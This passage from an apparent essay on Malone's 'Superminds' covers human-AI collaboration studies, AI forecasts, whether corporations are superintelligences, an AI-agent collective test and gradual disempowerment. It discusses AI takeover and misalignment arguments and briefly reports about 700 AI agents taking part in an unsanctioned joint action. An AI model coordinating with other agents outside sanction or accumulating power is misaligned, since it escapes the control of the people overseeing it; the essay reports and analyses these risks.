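But the researchers assembled these groups afterwards from separate answers, so their members never met. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also cautions that the study used written cases rather than real patients, and that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the best treatment.

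Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, let people and AI influence each other. Players tried to guess a hidden word, and each guess was scored on how close it was in meaning. Each player made ten guesses, and the best one went to the next player, for ten rounds. Averaged over rounds, the best guesses scored significantly higher in chains that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model than in chains of only people or only AI. The AI kept to a narrow range of words when it played alone and did better after seeing human guesses. Pairing it with a different language model brought only marginal gains, so the advantage came from people and not just from variety. However, people were better than this AI at the game, and the 2024 analysis would predict synergy in that case.

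The groups may have done better than the pairs because of how they combined their judgements. In the football markets and the medical groups, nobody had to decide whether to overrule the machine, because a price or a formula gave weight to both human and machine judgements. This supports one of the book's main ideas, that how a group makes decisions affects how intelligent it is. It also suggests that the usual arrangement, in which AI advises and a person decides, may be a poor way to use either.

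As AI improves, there will be less room for synergy on tasks with right answers. When AI is right 73 per cent of the time, a human partner can add at most 27 percentage points, but when it is right 97 per cent of the time, a partner can add at most three. People would have to catch those few errors without introducing more of their own.

### What the averages leave out

The 2024 analysis excluded tasks that people and AI could only do together, because it required a score for each alone. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence describes one such task, in which fifty people who could not program used GPT-3, an early language model, to write software about as well as human programmers did, and more cheaply. Neither they nor GPT-3 could have done it alone. This is a very strong form of synergy, but it may not last. Today's models can write software with far less help, so a person doing the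 same task now would probably add little beyond the request.

Better-designed collaboration might also produce synergy where simple advice does not. In *Supermind Ideator: How Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration Can Increase Creativity*, Heyman, Rick and colleagues (2024) tested the tool built on Malone's design method. They found that its users produced significantly more innovative ideas than people using ChatGPT or people working alone. This is stronger evidence than the favourable reactions in the tool's earlier trial, and it shows that how people work with a model matters. But both comparison groups were made up of people, so to show synergy the researchers would also need to compare the users' ideas with those the model produces using the same techniques by itself.

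Finally, people may be worth including for reasons other than their accuracy. These experiments could not test the role Malone later stressed for people, setting goals and judging results, because the experimenters had decided in advance what counted as a good answer. Vaccaro and her co-authors add that people can be valuable in medicine or bail decisions if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when AI is more accurate on average. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they support a narrower claim than the book's claim that mixed groups would be more intelligent.

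### The premises in 2026

The claim that computers have only specialised intelligence is no longer true. The same language models write software, diagnose illnesses and extract statistics from scientific papers. Malone's guess that general AI would be a combination of specialised parts also looks mostly wrong. Developers do build systems from many cooperating agents, but in *AutoAnalysis* each agent is a general-purpose model. One model screens abstracts and checks publication details, and another reads the papers and extracts the results. People start with general models and give them specialised jobs, which is close to the reverse of what Minsky had in mind.

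"Many decades away" also looks badly wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This forecast could be wrong, and the group has just moved its dates sharply, but the forecast doesn't rest only on speculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

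For now, that acceleration is human augmentation on the scale of a company, and a striking example of what Malone hoped for. Even a superhuman AI researcher would not settle the question of synergy, because "superhuman" is defined by comparing AI alone with people alone, without considering a mixed team. It would, however, remove Malone's reason for expecting the mixed team to win, which is that people supply the general intelligence. People would then have to contribute something else the AI lacked, such as information it could not get or judgments with different errors from its own.

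### The forecast about jobs

Malone told Baskin that "we should probably relax" about losing jobs to machines. He argued that automation had not caused long-term mass unemployment before, because people and machines went on to do new things together. He expected new jobs to outnumber those that disappeared, but wanted help for displaced workers, including retraining, better job matching and, where necessary, financial support.

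The United States had not seen mass unemployment by late 2026, so the forecast has held so far, but it has not yet been put to a hard test. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people were still better than machines at most of the new tasks that emerged. AI with general abilities might learn those new tasks too. Augmentation also doesn't protect jobs by itself. If AI lets each employee do more, a company can expand its output or cut its staff, and the choice depends largely on how much more it can sell.

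Malone's recent research helps to show which kinds of work AI is likely to affect first. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), with Malone as senior author, broke down the roughly 20,000 tasks in the US government's database of occupations into simpler activities, then matched 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots to the activities they perform. They estimated that work with information accounts for 72 per cent of the market value of AI and physical work for 12 per cent, and that 1.6 per cent of activities account for more than 60 per cent of the value.

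The method probably understates AI's reach, so this concentration doesn't show that most work is safe. It assigns each application to its primary activity, so a general-purpose chatbot that can help with hundreds of tasks is not counted under most of them. The researchers found no applications devoted mainly to authorising, assigning or giving orders. They think this may be partly because of people's preferences and concerns about accountability, as well as the limits of the technology. If so, some jobs will last because people want a person to be accountable for the decision, even if a machine could make it better.

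## Are corporations already superintelligences?

If companies can do what no person could do alone, it is tempting to conclude that superintelligence already exists. People who write about AI often reach that conclusion by an argument like this:

1. Corporations can outthink any individual.
2. Corporations pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's.
3. Anything that outthinks people and pursues goals at odds with theirs is a misaligned superintelligence.
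4. Misaligned superintelligence therefore already exists.

People draw opposite lessons from this, and some conclude that AI will be manageable. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good", and predicts that life with intelligent machines will be very different from the nightmare most people imagine. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* also argues against worrying, because organisations already have preferences and a lot of power to act on them.

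Others conclude that the danger is already here. *The UFAI among us*, whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", describes the corporation as an AI made of people and suggests that its goals can differ widely from theirs. A MetaFilter discussion called *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang on where the fear of AI comes from. He wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

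Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that people lack on their own. Weyl wants engineers to treat AI as another way to extend human relationships. He thinks AI systems separated from people are dangerous, because they lack stabilizing feedback, and not useful, because they play no part in how people produce things. His model is kaizen, the system Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Line workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own steps.

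Weyl's version is easier to defend than the four-step argument because he tests for intelligence differently. He cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information by an internal logic than about whether it completes tasks as a person would. A church can pass that test without outthinking anyone. But this also makes his examples weak evidence of how a machine that far outthought every church and company would behave. His design advice is close to Malone's "computers in the group", and it could be right whether or not companies are superintelligences. The claim that separated systems are not useful looks weaker now that models can write software with little help.

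### What the argument can take from Malone

The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence says in its summary of *Superminds* that groups can be "far smarter" than individual people. Malone counts every company as a supermind, and in Perlego's preview he says companies are a kind that is usually easy to see. This supports a modest form of the first premise, that companies can do things no individual can. His account of social media feeds that serve advertisers at users' expense gives some support to the second premise.

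The rest of the argument comes from people other than Malone. He requires only that a group "seems intelligent", and a bankrupt start-up or a crowd on a pavement can meet that test. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word only for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A company does not meet that standard by being superb at making cars, just as Watson did not meet it by winning at *Jeopardy!*.

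### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

Corporations clearly fail the test of speed. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute. A company can get through an enormous amount of work in a year, but it can't complete a single chain of thought faster than the people doing the thinking. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n people split the rest perfectly, the job speeds up by a factor of

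1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, 1,000 people finish it 9.9 times as fast as one person, and no number of people can finish it 10 times as fast. These figures leave out the time people spend talking to each other. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, observes that companies are often slower than their members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company applied its own intelligence earlier, in setting up procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years.

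Collective superintelligence is the kind of superintelligence that corporations come closest to. AISafety.info gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once, tasks that can be divided into pieces small enough for one person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, adds that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But Bostrom's definition excludes existing companies. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives it as a system whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and today's corporations are among those current systems.

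It is unclear how much more intelligent better organisation could make a human group. The computer scientist Daniel Weld told Axios, in *The upside of humans* (2018), that specially organised groups of people could "get to superhuman intelligence first", before machines. A comment on AISafety.info's article suggests that ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one. Neither gives an example of an organisation that has done so across many domains.

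Quality is harder to judge. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Simple statistics give this thought experiment some support. Suppose each person in a group proposes one idea, the quality of ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the group always picks the best. The best idea will average about 131 with ten people, 150 with 100 people and 165 with 1,000 people, so each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement. The calculation also overstates the gains, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognise the best one.

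Groups can do more than pick from a list. They can also combine ideas. An airliner, for example, contains more engineering than anyone could hold in their head. Yudkowsky claims that corporate strategy does not combine in this way. He writes that if Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player but would not have played far above that person's level. He knows of no method for merging many people's strategic judgement into something much better than the best of them. Malone's imagined contests for Procter & Gamble would be an attempt at such a method.

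### Kasparov versus the World

A chess game played in 1999 tests this claim about strategy. Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played against anyone who wanted to vote over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the "World Team" played whichever move got the most votes. Players had about a day for each move. Microsoft, which hosted the game, recruited four teenage experts to recommend moves in public. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

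Yudkowsky cites the result alongside his Go example, as a case where a crowd could not beat one outstanding player. By contrast, Michael Nielsen (2007), in *Kasparov versus the World*, argues that the World played far better than any of its members could have alone, and he credits its co-ordination. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who had recently become US women's champion, read the public forum and corresponded with stronger players. She also kept a public "analysis tree" of possible moves, with the best arguments for and against them. From the 10th move to the 50th, the World always played what she recommended. In 1996, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten internet voters who lacked this kind of co-ordination.

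The two readings are compatible because Kasparov was not a member of the World Team. His victory shows that a large group can lose to one person, so the team was not a superintelligence in chess. But Nielsen may well be right that the team played better than its own best member would have alone.

It is less clear that the size of the crowd mattered. A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay gave most of the credit to Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman. He thought the slow pace had removed much of Kasparov's advantage, since everybody could consult books and try moves on a real board, and that three weaker grandmasters analysing together would have been favourites against him. Another commenter, who had voted in the game, said he rarely looked at the other advisers' suggestions after move 18. Both sides used chess programs. Nobody measured how well Krush would have done alone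 with the same time and software, so we cannot separate the contribution of the thousands from that of a few.

The ending shows one of the limits on groups, which is that they can have a good enough idea and fail to recognise it. Later computer analysis proved that the position was still a draw after move 50. On move 54 the adviser Étienne Bacrot recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the World chose Krush's recommendation, which lost by force.

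### Does a corporation have a goal?

The second premise is that profit is a corporation's goal, just as winning is a chess program's goal. Economists often find it useful to model companies this way, but Yudkowsky points out that the people inside a company don't all work towards the same goal. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of going to prison, or may be lazy about competitors. Employees will only do so much to keep the company alive. The paperclip maximiser, the standard thought experiment about misaligned AI, is a machine that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have acted very badly towards the outside world, but that even they consist of people who might object to being turned into paperclips.

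Corporations also face rivals of equal size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and public opinion. The people behind all of these think as fast as the corporations' own staff. Much of the pressure falls on directors and managers personally, which makes it more effective. For example, if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit.

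Because of these restraints, neither lesson follows easily. The comforting lesson holds only if restraints that work on slow organisations full of people would also work on a fast machine with no people in it. As for the alarming lesson, Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. His criticism is fair when someone uses the point to dismiss concern about AI. But a person can worry about both, and the worries are connected, because corporations build most advanced AI and choose what it is for.

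Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses corporations more carefully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), to test the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. According to that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and the systems will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that nearly all the reasoning still applies. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than an individual. Yet few people expect corporations to end the world, so an argument implying that outcome proves too much.

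Grace anticipates the reply that corporations differ from AI because they contain people, are not smart enough or are not coherent enough. She answers that the argument then needs to mention those differences and show that AI lacks the same restraints. Yudkowsky's comparison suggests several possible differences, including that an AI could think much faster than a company, rewrite the algorithms it thinks with and run many copies that co-operate perfectly. These are good reasons to expect AI to be harder to restrain, but they make a general argument depend on empirical claims about particular systems. Grace also questions whether economic pressure would produce AI that pursues a goal as relentlessly as the paperclip maximiser does. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

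Another reply is that Grace should have compared AI with governments instead of companies. The most powerful organisations are the natural comparison for the most powerful AI, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. Companies may look safer partly because governments would never let them keep nuclear weapons. This makes Grace's comparison less reassuring, but no government has ever ruled everyone and none seems to last forever, so the record does not clearly favour either side.

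Grace also makes an argument that supports Malone. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and better co-ordination, not individual intelligence. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to match a project like the atomic bomb, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. If Grace is right, the important comparison is between human society and a society of AIs.

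### When the members are AI

Most of the limits on corporations come from their members. People think at human speed, can't be copied and have to explain things to each other in words. *The UFAI among us* adds that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. A company of AI agents could in principle escape all of these limits. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, considered automating corporations themselves as well as their workers. He imagined an economy like a strategy game in which players mine resources to conquer territory that yields more resources, in an endless cycle. He admitted that he had probably gone too far.

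So far, a large number of members has not been enough to produce such an organisation. In the Superminds Test, Li and colleagues examined whether MoltBook's more than two million AI agents could collectively beat their best member, the same standard used for synergy in the human-AI experiments. The test had three tiers, each a precondition for the next: basic interaction, combining information and joint reasoning. To test joint reasoning, the researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. Two leading models answering alone got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent right. Discussions on MoltBook reached the right answer on three questions, or 0.14 per cent.

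Most of that gap arose because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions produced three right answers, while the two models got five and seven right. That difference is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, but there is no sign that discussion helped. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. The researchers also showed nine models the comments that didn't contain explicit answers, to see whether the discussion held useful ideas. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

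On the middle tier, the platform's agents did not respond to 93 of the 103 school-level maths problems, but 11 of their 12 attempted answers were correct. On the lowest tier, they did not respond to 35 of the 50 counting posts, and only six of their 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence properly.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers asked the individual models to answer but left MoltBook's agents free to ignore the question. A human company would also do badly if its employees could ignore their work. The result is still useful evidence about what makes a group intelligent, because MoltBook had many members but very little of what Malone's kinds of supermind use to reach decisions. It had no manager to assign a question, no payment for an answer and apparently no strong norm of helping. The result therefore counts against the idea that intelligence emerges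 from scale, but leaves open what AI agents could do in a well-designed organisation. Large groups of agents can sometimes act together without being told to: in August 2026, METR reported that about 700 AI agents had taken part in an unsanctioned joint action.

### Would institutions still serve people?

An organisation of AI agents could change whom institutions serve without being superintelligent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence beyond their formal rights, because they can strike, leave or refuse to obey. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, and competition will put pressure on any that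 keep using people when AI is cheaper.

The changes could reinforce each other. A company could spend its profits from AI on lobbying for rules that favour automation, and a government that taxed such companies would depend less on its citizens' wages. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or even having bad goals. The argument also makes the example of corporations less reassuring, because the people inside a corporation are one of the main restraints on it.

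A serious objection is that people don't have to be useful to keep power. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many countries they vote, own property and receive pensions. If AI systems do what their owners and users ask, citizens and shareholders could also use them to notice and resist harmful changes. But pensions depend on governments that still need the consent of working people, many of whom expect to retire themselves. Ownership also protects only those who own something, and many people have little besides their ability to work. The objection is therefore much stronger if a society spreads ownership and enforces voting rights before AI replaces most workers, because afterwards most people would have less leverage to demand either.
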